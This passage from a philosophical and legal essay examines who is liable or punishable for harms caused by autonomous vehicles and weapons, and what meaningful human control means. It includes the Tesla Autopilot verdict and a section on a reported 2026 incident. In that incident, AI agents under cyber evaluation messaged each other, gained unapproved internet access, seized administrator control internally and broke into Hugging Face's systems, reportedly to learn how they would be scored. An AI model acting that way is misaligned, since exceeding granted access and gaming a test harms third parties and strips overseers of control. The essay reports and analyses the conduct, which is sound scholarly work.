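The students are in danger themselves and do not threaten anyone directly, so this is not ordinary defensive liability. Kauppinen extends the idea behind McMahan's account, which is that the costs of a risky choice should fall on the person who made it. On his view, a person is liable to accidental harm if someone can shift the risk to her and she meets three conditions:

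- She was in a position to know that her action created a non-negligible risk of a situation like this one.
- She could have done something else without unreasonable cost to herself or others.
- She acted voluntarily.

When nobody involved is liable, Kauppinen favours minimising harm, but limits how far many small harms can add up to outweigh a serious one. On this view, a driver should destroy a thousand parked cars rather than permanently damage one cyclist's arm.

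He applies this to Jerry, whose well-maintained self-driving car goes out of control through freak circumstances. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Either course carries a high risk of death. The argument, slightly condensed, is as follows:

1. Jerry chose to use the car, knowing or being able to know that it might put someone in danger, and he had reasonable alternatives.
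2. He is therefore liable to harm, though only to a low degree because he was careful.
3. Janey is not liable to harm from traffic.
4. A third party who can direct a risk towards either a liable person or one who is not must choose the liable person, unless other moral considerations, such as a special obligation, intervene.
5. The programmer is a third party.
6. The programmer should therefore make the car direct the risk, or a larger share of it, towards Jerry by default.

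Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen thinks he and Janey should share the burden if possible. A death can't be divided between them, but the software could choose at random whom to endanger, perhaps with a four-in-five chance of choosing Jerry and a one-in-five chance of choosing Janey.

In the truck case, this lottery works well only when the risks are equal. If hitting the wall has a 60% chance of killing the courier and going straight has a 60% chance of killing the pedestrian, the courier's overall risk is 0.8 × 60% = 48% and the pedestrian's is 0.2 × 60% = 12%, so the expected number of deaths stays at 0.60. If the courier's risk from the wall is only 20%, the lottery gives the courier a 16% risk and the pedestrian 12%, or 0.28 expected deaths, compared with 0.20 if the truck always swerved. It would be odd to accept more deaths in order to hold a lottery for the courier, who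 faces the smaller danger.

Kauppinen's main opponents are Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who argue that a user whose car crashes acted no differently from any other user and was just unlucky. Kauppinen agrees that bad luck removes blame but denies that it removes liability. The dispute over the conscientious driver is the same. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's point is stronger for money than for injuries, because insurance can spread the financial cost of a crash across all users but can't spread the injuries of the user in the car.

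Others reject the fifth step and would let users choose their own settings. A driver who has lost control may be permitted to let her car hit a stranger instead of steering into a ravine, because people are morally allowed to give their own lives some priority. Kauppinen leaves that open, but he thinks nobody may program a car in advance to kill an innocent person for the user's sake, because accepting a tiny chance of dying in a rare accident is much less demanding than accepting nearly certain death. This is a good reply, and it also explains why the rules for programming can be stricter than the rules for driving.

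His view is harder to accept where it departs from McMahan's. He suggests that a conscientious driver may not be liable to defensive harm, yet thinks that a stranger with a remote control must send her into the ravine to save a sunbather. It is unclear why the sunbather should be less free than the stranger to crash her car, when doing so would save the same life.

The argument may not apply to a courier whose employer sends him out in a driverless truck. Jerry chose his car, but the courier's only alternative may be losing his job. If that is too much to expect of him, he does not meet Kauppinen's second condition. The haulage company is the real user, but steering the truck differently cannot shift the physical harm to the company. Protecting the pedestrian by endangering the courier would then have to be justified by the difference in risk. A child passenger is an even clearer case, since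 the child did not choose to travel.

A vehicle would also need to distinguish the reckless students from the lost runners. Kauppinen doubts that present or near-future vehicles can recognize people's reasons for acting. He suggests requiring human drivers to take over where collisions with people are most likely, but he doesn't conclude that countries should ban these vehicles, since they could save many lives. Human control might save some innocent people but increase the total number of accidents.

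Manufacturers might not cooperate either. As *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) points out, firms usually base their decisions on what consumers want, so they may not follow an ethical rule that cuts their profits. Buyers may avoid a car that puts more of the risk on them. If they then keep driving older, more dangerous cars, a fairer rule could lead to more deaths, which a regulator would have to take into account.

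### Whether human permissions carry over to machines

Kauppinen assumes that designers may program a vehicle to do only what a human driver would be permitted to do. Human permissions do not obviously apply to "autonomised harming", in which an algorithm decides whether to harm someone and whom. A woman who kills her attacker has a right to live, and he has a duty not to kill her, but the truck's software has no rights or duties.

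Self-defence cannot justify a machine's use of lethal force, at least if the machine has no moral standing. A human guard may kill an attacker to save her own life, but a patrol robot has no life to save. If it kills to avoid damage, it kills to protect its owner's property. If it may use lethal force at all, it may do so only to defend people, and the justification comes from their rights.

Because a machine has no duties, it is also harder to say how it could wrong anyone. If violating a right means breaching a duty, the truck seems not to violate the pedestrian's rights by hitting him. Treating the collision as bad luck, like a lightning strike, ignores the people who put the truck on the road. One could instead accept Thomson's view that even a falling body can violate a right, but McMahan rejects that view. Designers could also program the truck to behave as though it had duties. It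 would then follow rules without understanding them, like the person in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by consulting a rulebook.

The simplest answer is that the developer and the company have the duties, and in the truck case the developer breached one. That answer fails only if a machine does harm that nobody had a duty to prevent. Even then, the pedestrian has a claim to life, and a bystander can stop the truck on the basis of that claim without deciding whether the truck has wronged anyone.

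A machine's permission to defend other people should also be narrower than a human's. People have some permissions because they may favour their own lives, and some excuses because they act under pressure. A frightened soldier may have an excuse for shooting someone who turns out to be harmless, but an autonomous weapon feels no fear, so its designers should not allow it everything we forgive in soldiers. A government that sets rules for cars must likewise value the lives of passengers and pedestrians equally, even if a passenger may favour his own.

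One principle could explain both why a car should minimise harm and why a weapon should attack only people who are liable. The principle is that people who are not liable should be protected from harm as far as possible. On an ordinary street that includes nearly everyone, while in a war many people may be liable. Some conclude instead that different principles must apply to cars and weapons.

Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five others. Using a robot to push him would not make the act permissible. The man has the same claim not to be used, whether a person or a robot pushes him. Even if pushing him is wrong because of what it shows about the person who does it, the engineer who programmed the robot to push people did have intentions, although the robot has no character or intentions of the relevant kind. Where nobody can discover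 why a machine chose its target, it may be impossible to tell whether a death was a side effect or the means to an end. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians and destroys a nearby weapons factory, whether the killing was justified could depend on that distinction.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined in, most commonly to learn how the test would be scored. Unlike the distant developer of the truck, OpenAI was still running the agents and could stop them.

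In its technical report, OpenAI gives these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and gaining internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, responders traced an alert to a cyber evaluation. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took it offline, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
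- From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the intrusion.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents with the intrusion on 20 July, told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation involved.

The leaders who handled the July 5 response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response.

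Hugging Face knew much less. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had removed the intruder, closed the route the intruder had used and reported the matter to law enforcement, but that it did not know which model was behind the attack.

None of these reports discusses which losses Hugging Face could rightly have imposed on OpenAI. The accounts of defensive liability mostly concern injury and death, so applying them to lost data, money and working time goes beyond their arguments.

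On McMahan's account, OpenAI was clearly responsible for the threat. It was more responsible than the conscientious driver because it chose to test powerful agents with reduced safeguards and had seen agents get past its controls. Its culpability is less certain, because the people who saw the early signs were not always those with authority to act on them. But a company shouldn't escape liability to modest harm merely because its teams failed to share information.

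The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. An employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Neither statement determines what Hugging Face was permitted to do. The absence of malice matters more to Ferzan's account, which requires fault, though recklessness would be enough. Proportionality depends on the damage Hugging Face and its users faced, whatever the agents were trying to do.

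Suppose Hugging Face had identified OpenAI as the source on 12 July, while the intrusion was under way. Blocking the agents on its own systems would have needed no special justification. It should also have called OpenAI and asked it to stop the evaluation, because calling would have taken almost no effort. If OpenAI had refused, or nobody had answered while the damage grew, Hugging Face could rightly have forced the evaluation to stop, had it been able to. OpenAI had a duty to stop its agents, so it would have had little ground to complain about losing a test run. Hugging Face could not rightly have shut down ChatGPT to put pressure on the company, because millions of uninvolved people would have lost the service.

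Hugging Face did not need to strike at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when the two companies' security teams connected. A strike after that could have been necessary only if the agents were about to return and Hugging Face could not keep them out. The agents remained active inside OpenAI's network until 19 July, so a new attack was conceivable. But Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, and OpenAI itself stopped the evaluation once it knew they were its own.

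The agents had also worked through other people's systems. OpenAI found that they had used accounts on four other services in connection with the intrusion, including one to relay their activity and another to store data. The technology chief of Modal, a cloud company, said that a customer had left a system open to anyone on the internet (quoted in Willison 2026). An investigator who traced the attack only as far as one of these systems might have blamed its owner, who knew nothing about it.

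Owners who left passwords exposed or systems open were careless, but they were much less responsible than OpenAI. If suspending one of their accounts for a few hours had been the only quick way to protect Hugging Face's users, it would have been reasonable to ask the service to do it. Deleting the owner's files would have been much harder to justify, and shutting down the whole service would have harmed customers who had not been careless. An owner who lost work because of a justified suspension would still have a claim to compensation, most obviously from OpenAI.

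## When someone may be punished for what a machine did

Once the truck has hit the pedestrian, harming the developer cannot save him. A court that sends the developer to prison therefore needs a different justification from a bystander who could have saved the pedestrian by turning the truck towards the developer. The developer's blameworthiness is part of the court's justification, but it is not enough, because people are to blame for many things that no court should punish, such as breaking a promise to a friend.

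### What punishment requires beyond blame

States mostly punish wrongs that injure people, endanger them or seriously violate their rights in other ways, but some dangerous conduct is lawful. In *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Canato (2025) discusses "permitted risk", the legal concept for the danger that remains after people have taken every precaution the law demands. Putting a well-tested truck on a public road is a permitted risk, even though some truck will eventually hit someone, but releasing it with a known fault that could be fixed in a week probably is not. Canato warns that it is harder to decide which risks are permitted for AI systems, because even experts cannot fully predict how these systems will behave.

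Punishment also requires more culpability than blame does. The conscientious technician who forgot to reconnect an alarm may deserve criticism, but many people would think prison appropriate only if she had been reckless or grossly negligent, meaning far less careful than others could reasonably expect.

People must also have had fair notice that their conduct was a crime. If no rule limited the number of trucks per supervisor, convicting the manager under one passed after the collision would be unfair. Charging the manager with an offence that already existed, such as manslaughter, could be fair, because everyone knows the law forbids killing people through recklessness.

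Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a bystander with two seconds to act has to rely on what she can see. Meeting the prosecutors' standard would be hard in the manager's case. In the invented figures used earlier, the chance that the fault would lead a truck to hit someone during the year was 0.60 with eight trucks per supervisor and 0.30 with two. Suppose that a truck does hit someone, and that having fewer trucks per supervisor never makes a collision more likely. The chance that assigning two trucks per supervisor would have prevented the collision is then (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%. The manager committed a serious wrong by doubling the risk of a collision, but a charge of causing this particular death should fail.

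Finally, only some people are entitled to punish. Anyone may stop the truck, but the pedestrian's brother may not imprison the developer, even if the developer is guilty and the brother can prove it. A court can hear the developer's side and impose a single sentence, whereas several angry relatives might each impose their own.

### Grounds for punishing

Retributivists hold that culpable wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongs, whether or not the suffering does any further good. On McMahan's account of defence, harm must avert a threat, and the person who suffers it need not deserve it. A person can therefore be liable to defensive harm but not punishment, or the reverse. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill the conscientious driver while her car is out of control, but if he jumps clear, she deserves no punishment. The developer, at home two hundred miles away, is not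 liable to defensive harm but may deserve years in prison.

On another view, offenders forfeit their right against punishment when they violate the rights of others. Defensive liability is also the loss of a right, but an attacker regains his protection against defensive force once he is no longer a threat, whereas an offender may still be punished years later. Proponents have to explain why the offender's right stays lost, for how long, and why only the state may punish him. Forfeiture also shows only that punishing the developer would not wrong him, not that there is a reason to punish him.

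One reason to punish someone is to deter others. H. L. A. Hart held that the general aim of punishment is to reduce crime, but that courts may pursue this aim only by punishing people who have broken the law. On this view, a court could imprison the developer so that other developers repair known faults, but could not imprison his innocent colleague, even if that would frighten other developers more. Defence usually prevents harm by stopping the person who poses the threat, whereas deterrence harms one person to influence others. Hart's limit protects the innocent, but it does not fully explain why the state may harm the guilty for that purpose.

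Victor Tadros offers an explanation based on the developer's duty not to endanger the pedestrian. Since the developer breached that duty and cannot undo the injury, he owes the pedestrian something in its place, such as protection from future wrongs. He cannot protect anyone very well by himself, but the state can make him contribute by punishing him, which deters others. His punishment also protects people he never harmed, while the punishment of other offenders protects his victim. Tadros's case of the two hired killers, in which each employer has to help stop the other's killer, involves the same sort of exchange.

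Of these grounds, Tadros's is the closest to defensive liability, since he thinks defensive harm and punishment both enforce a duty to protect people. This creates a difficulty, because he also thinks the engineer of the remote-controlled plane can have a duty to bear harm even though he could not have known about its flaw. If a blameless person can have such a duty, it is not obvious why the state may not punish him to deter others who build planes. The best answer is probably that punishment also condemns the person, and condemning someone who did nothing wrong would be a lie, however useful. It is also less clear what the developer owes a pedestrian who has died, though the pedestrian would presumably have wanted his family protected.

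### The wish to punish

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher argued that automation will create retribution gaps, in which people want someone punished for a harm but no one deserves punishment. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give a slightly adapted version of his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can justly hold a self-learning, autonomous system morally responsible for what it does.
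2. In some situations, nobody can justly hold a programmer, user or owner morally responsible for it either.
3. Such systems can therefore cause harm for which no one is responsible.
4. People are retributivists. When an agent causes harm, they want to hold someone responsible and punish them.
5. If people look for someone who deserves punishment and there is no such person, there is a retribution gap.

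The second premise is the claim that Matthias and Sparrow defend, and it is open to the same replies. It does not fit the original truck case, where the developer knew of the fault. But a retribution gap can exist even when someone is to blame, if that person was only careless and punishment requires more than carelessness. A related problem arises in large teams, where each engineer's small share of the fault may justify only a mild penalty for a death. The same mismatch arises in ordinary driving, since a driver who looks away for a second can kill someone, and her punishment will seem small beside the loss.

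Some psychologists would question the fourth premise. Kneer and Christen note that the evidence is mixed, and that the psychologist Fiery Cushman has produced much data suggesting that punishment serves social purposes. People might also satisfy the wish to punish by attacking the machine. In the television comedy *Fawlty Towers*, a hotel owner whose car breaks down shouts at it and beats it with a branch. If relatives felt better after watching a company crush the truck, their wish would be satisfied even though nobody who deserved punishment had received it.

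A widespread wish to punish can do damage when nobody deserves punishment. A strict retributivist could say that this gap is nothing to worry about, because no guilty person goes free, but that is right only as far as desert is concerned. Danaher's main worry is scapegoating. Kneer and Christen divide this into honest mistakes, in which people blame the wrong person or thing, and deliberate manipulation, in which a company encourages customers to blame its robot. Danaher also makes two much more speculative suggestions, that people could lose trust in the law if courts kept refusing to punish anyone, and that opponents of retributivism might use the gap to win support.

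### An experiment in three countries

Kneer and Christen tested people's reactions with a story based on Sparrow's aircraft. A general sends a combat aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing all of them. The pilot is an experienced human in one version and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other. They recruited 398 people online and kept the answers of 307 (103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

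Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human pilot, a large difference of 0.89 standard deviations overall. The gap was widest in Germany (1.22) and narrowest in the United States (0.62). The AI's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in Germany and the United States, but did not differ significantly from the midpoint in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, by 0.65 standard deviations, but still less responsible than the human pilot. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions.

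Kneer and Christen conclude that the wish for retribution is so strong that people assign roughly the same total responsibility whoever flies the aircraft. The data support a weaker conclusion, because participants rated moral responsibility and nobody asked them whether they wanted to punish anyone or how severely. Someone could call the AI responsible and still think punishing it would be absurd. Participants were also told that the AI could make its own decisions, which may have led them to credit it with abilities that today's weapons lack. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may wrongly attribute intentions to such systems, or may talk as if the systems had intentions without really believing it. They also acknowledge that they tested only one story, in three rich and industrialised countries.

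Other experiments they review had conflicting results. Shank and DeSanti found that people judged AI systems less harshly than humans for the same violations, while Malle and colleagues and several other groups found that people blamed machines about as much as humans, or more. Feier and colleagues (2022) studied punishment directly and found that superiors escaped it more easily when they delegated a task to a machine than when they delegated it to a person. If that holds outside the laboratory, a manager who wants to avoid punishment has a reason to automate a dangerous decision.

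### Prosecuting the safety driver

The simplest way to find someone to punish is to look for a person whose own recklessness or negligence contributed to the harm. Arizona prosecutors did this after the Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. They dropped the criminal investigation of Uber in March 2019. That November, the US National Transportation Safety Board found failings by both Uber and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. A grand jury indicted Vasquez in August 2020 for negligently causing the death (Bo 2022, *Are programmers in or ‘out of’ control?*). She had allegedly been streaming television on her phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

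Endangerment seems to describe what Vasquez did wrong better than homicide does, since the alert came too late for her to prevent the collision. Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car also put people at risk, yet only she faced charges. Bo sees the case as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible and overlook programmers and developers.

Evidence may be part of the explanation. A phone's records can show what one person was doing in the minutes before a crash, whereas a staffing decision may involve several managers who each knew only some of the risks. This makes the person nearest the crash easier to convict, whether or not she was the most culpable. Someone had done something wrong in Tempe, so the case was not a retribution gap. The difficulty was that prosecutors could prosecute some of the people involved more easily than others.

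### Prosecuting programmers

In the published version of the same work, *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), Bo asks when a programmer could be guilty of homicide under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, and under the German criminal code. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who causes a death commits manslaughter if they consciously disregarded a substantial risk of it, and negligent homicide if they should have noticed the risk but didn't. Under the German code, willingly accepting the risk of a death is enough for manslaughter, and negligent homicide is a separate crime.

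The truck's developer knew of the fault, so the charge would depend on whether the risk was substantial. A defense lawyer would point to the tiny risk on a single trip, and a prosecutor to the risk across the whole fleet. The prosecutor has the better argument, because the developer was deciding whether to release the software to the whole fleet.

The prosecutor must also prove causation. Courts require more than proof that the pedestrian would have lived but for the developer's act, because that is true of countless acts, including the haulage company's purchase of the truck. They add tests such as whether the harm was foreseeable or whether it belonged to the risk that made the act reckless. In Bo's view, programmers are responsible for risks that they could have foreseen and had a duty to prevent as part of their work. She calls these duties their "functional obligations".

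A badly designed algorithm that fails to recognise pedestrians could therefore lead to a conviction. Another company's error in labelling the training data probably could not lead to one, and neither could a collision with someone who unforeseeably slips into the road. Hacking is a middle case, since programmers may have to guard against foreseeable attacks.

Bo also excludes the design of alerts and displays from the programmer's obligations. That is reasonable for an engineer who never worked on them, but somebody at the company did. If courts divided criminal responsibility strictly by job, nobody might be responsible for the supervisor's late alert, particularly if the company never decided who should check how quickly alerts arrived. In that case a prosecutor should look at the person who organised the work.

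Punishing someone for what a weapon did is harder still, because negligence cannot make a programmer guilty of a war crime. If a careless programming error led Sparrow's aircraft to bomb the surrendering soldiers, the programmer would have committed no war crime, though she might still have broken her own country's laws. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of indiscriminate attack, but lawyers dispute whether it is enough under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Bo argues that excluding recklessness as well as negligence would rule out convictions in most of the cases people expect, since few programmers will intend such attacks.

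### Commanders and the machine that commits no crime

Another possibility is to punish someone higher up for failing to control the machine. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for the crimes of forces under her effective command and control if:

- she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing crimes or were about to;
- she did not take all the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the proper authorities; and
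- the crimes resulted from her failure to control the forces properly.

Each element assumes that the commander's subordinates have committed crimes. Bo points out that an AI system cannot have the guilty mind that a crime requires, so no subordinate has committed a crime when Sparrow's aircraft bombs the soldiers. The commander's duty to hand offenders over for prosecution also becomes meaningless, because an aircraft cannot be prosecuted.

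This matters less when the commander knew what the weapon would do. If she launched it knowing that it would bomb people who were surrendering, she attacked them herself, and a prosecutor does not need command responsibility. The difficulty arises when a commander should have known but did not. A legislature could cover that case by making it a crime to fail to prevent a weapon from doing what would be criminal if a soldier did it.

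Some writers would extend the idea to companies and treat senior managers as the commanders of the robots they release. Managers would then have fair notice that they were accountable, and a reason to install ways of shutting the robots down. But having notice does not make a manager culpable. After the Second World War, an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita over atrocities that his troops committed in the Philippines. Communications had broken down and he said he had not known of the atrocities, but he was executed. Many people think the verdict was unjust. A director who took every reasonable precaution would have the same complaint if a court imprisoned her for what a truck had learned to do.

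### New offences, companies and machines

A legislature can avoid some of the problems of proof by punishing the dangerous decision instead of the death. It could criminalize releasing a vehicle with a known safety fault, or giving a supervisor more vehicles than a safety regulator allows. A prosecutor would not have to show that a supervisor with two trucks would have reacted faster. The developer would also be equally guilty whether or not the truck hit anyone, which seems right if punishment should depend on what he controlled. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a step in this direction. It makes it an offence for companies to withhold or misstate certain safety information about self-driving vehicles, and creates a more serious offence where death or serious injury results.

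Such offences have to be narrow, or companies might hold back technology that would save lives. Canato prefers to handle most of these breaches outside criminal law, by holding companies liable for violating technical and safety standards without requiring proof of fault. She combines this with restorative justice, in which those harmed and those responsible discuss what happened and how to repair the harm. This discussion could give the pedestrian's family an explanation sooner than a trial would. But it is a poor substitute for a trial if the developer hid what he knew, because the family then also has a claim to have someone in authority condemn what he did.

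Punishing the company itself is appealing when knowledge is spread among its employees. One engineer may know about the fault, another may know how many trucks are on the road, and a manager may know that alerts arrive late. None of them knows enough to be reckless, but a well-run company would have put the information together. Punishing the company can express criticism of its failure to do so. However, a company cannot go to prison, and shareholders, employees and customers who did nothing wrong may bear much of the cost of a fine. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people were dissatisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

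Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar whom Canato discusses, sees no good reason to exempt AI systems from criminal liability, because he thinks advanced systems might satisfy both the physical and the mental elements of a crime. Canato objects that they lack moral awareness and cannot feel guilt or remorse. Hallevy may be right that a court could find something like knowledge of a risk in a machine's records, but switching the machine off is a safety measure, not a punishment, unless the machine can understand censure. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could be stopped and retrained without anyone deciding whether they were guilty, and a prosecutor seeking a conviction would still have to find a person or company at fault.

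### Paying without being at fault

The pedestrian may be owed compensation for medical bills even if no one deserves prison. Eggert (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, argues that people who worry about responsibility gaps often confuse liability to punishment with a duty to compensate. Liability to punishment requires culpability, which in turn requires moral responsibility, but a duty to compensate requires neither. Someone can have that duty because they caused a harm, belong to the community that caused it, or benefited from an injustice. For example, a state may owe reparations for an unjust war even after everyone who started it has died.

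Eggert concludes that we need not worry about gaps in responsibility unless we are concerned with punishment. That conclusion is convincing for compensation but goes too far for blame, because the pedestrian's family can be compensated without learning whether anyone was at fault.

Strict liability is the main legal way to make someone pay without proof of fault. In an ordinary negligence case, the family would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the injury was foreseeable. This is difficult if the truck learned to cut corners near the kerb and nobody could have predicted it. Under strict liability for defective products, they would have to show that a defect in the truck caused the injury, but not that anyone had been careless. They might still have to argue that a truck that learns a dangerous habit is defective. A legislature could avoid that argument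 by making the haulage company pay whenever one of its driverless trucks hits a pedestrian who was not at fault.

Making a careful company pay can be fair because it earns money from the trucks and chose to put them on the road, while the pedestrian did neither. The company can also insure itself. These reasons would not justify imprisoning its director, because a prison sentence condemns the person who serves it. A payment that only restores what the victim lost need not imply that anyone did wrong.

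### Benavides v. Tesla

In some legal systems, a civil court can order both compensatory and punitive damages in a single case. Compensatory damages make up for the victim's loss. Punitive damages are meant to condemn the defendant and discourage others, so they need a justification much closer to the one for punishment.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible. According to Insurance Journal (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict in a fatal accident involving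 Autopilot.

The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and valued the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Insurance Journal reports compensatory damages against Tesla of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Since $19.5 million is about 33% of $59 million, these sums appear to be Tesla's share alone. If so, the jury valued Angulo's losses at about $70 million.

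| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Compensatory total | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | | about $243 million |

The compensatory award is divided according to each party's share of fault, but the punitive award is for Tesla's conduct alone. McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla refused to settle for the $60 million that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been willing to accept.

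Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supports the appeal, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the $200 million has no legal basis, partly because the jury found McGee primarily responsible. This is a weak reason, because two parties can both act recklessly, and one's larger share of the fault does not show that the other's conduct was innocent. The group's stronger claim is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. Tesla told Judge Bloom that its conduct did not show the "reckless disregard for human life" that Florida law requires for punitive damages.

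Whether Tesla may be punished depends on what it knew about the danger and what it led drivers to believe. In September 2026 the plaintiffs argued on appeal that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If they are right, McGee's inattention does not fully excuse Tesla, because a company that encourages drivers to rely too much on a system can foresee that some will stop watching the road.

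Another Florida case shows how much evidence of knowledge matters. In February 2025 a state appeals court barred a widow from seeking punitive damages from Tesla over a different crash in 2019, which had killed the driver of a Model 3. Capriel (2025), in *Tesla Wins Punitive Damages Appeal In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, reports that she had not proved that the company likely knew its self-driving feature would cause death or serious injury. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances, but Electrek reports that it died in committee in March 2026.

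In November 2026 Tesla was still asking the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the court accepts that argument, Tesla will owe no damages. If it finds only that Tesla was not reckless enough to punish, it could strike out the $200 million in punitive damages and leave Tesla to pay the $42.6 million in compensatory damages.

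## What meaningful human control consists of

Meaningful human control began as a demand about weapons. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons policy, proposed that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Governments took up the phrase in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report Denmark's view that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, and say that nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons by November 2015. They add that neither policy-makers nor engineers had a detailed account of what the phrase meant.

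### Legal status

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its member states asked a group of government experts to work out elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, and to report to a review conference in November 2026. No treaty yet defines meaningful human control or requires it by name. The expert group works by consensus, so a single state can block a definition.

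European law speaks of "human oversight" and leaves military systems aside. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose among job applicants. As Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
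- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button.

The measures must also suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Companies do not have to comply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

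A company could give a supervisor all of these powers on paper but assign her too many screens to watch for her to use them. Even if she could use them, she would not necessarily be responsible for everything the system did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what would make her, or anyone else, responsible for all of it.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control, Fischer and Ravizza's idea that a responsible person acts through a mechanism that responds to reasons and is her own. They treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act. Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.

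The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While you are in the kitchen, it starts to rain, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same two players. You come back, see Federer serving for the match, switch off the television and conclude that he is this year's champion. He does go on to win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

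For a weapon that attacks a building where children might be present, tracking requires roughly the following:

1. If children were there, the system would register that they were.
2. If no children were there, it would not register any.
3. If the facts or the people's moral reasons changed in a way that mattered, the system would change what it did.

A good record does not show that a system meets these conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies and classified new pictures without a mistake. It relied on snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A truck could have the same defect if it braked for pedestrians only because it detected painted crossings, where pedestrians nearly always appeared in its training data.

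The people a system should respond to need not include the person nearest to it. A truck should follow the traffic laws that legislators made, even if the courier inside would like it to go faster. How responsive a system must be also varies. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a shop robot should, and they accept that designers will have to set a reasonable threshold. Designers can also change the surroundings, since a truck that handles cyclists badly might still be under control on a road with a separate cycle lane.

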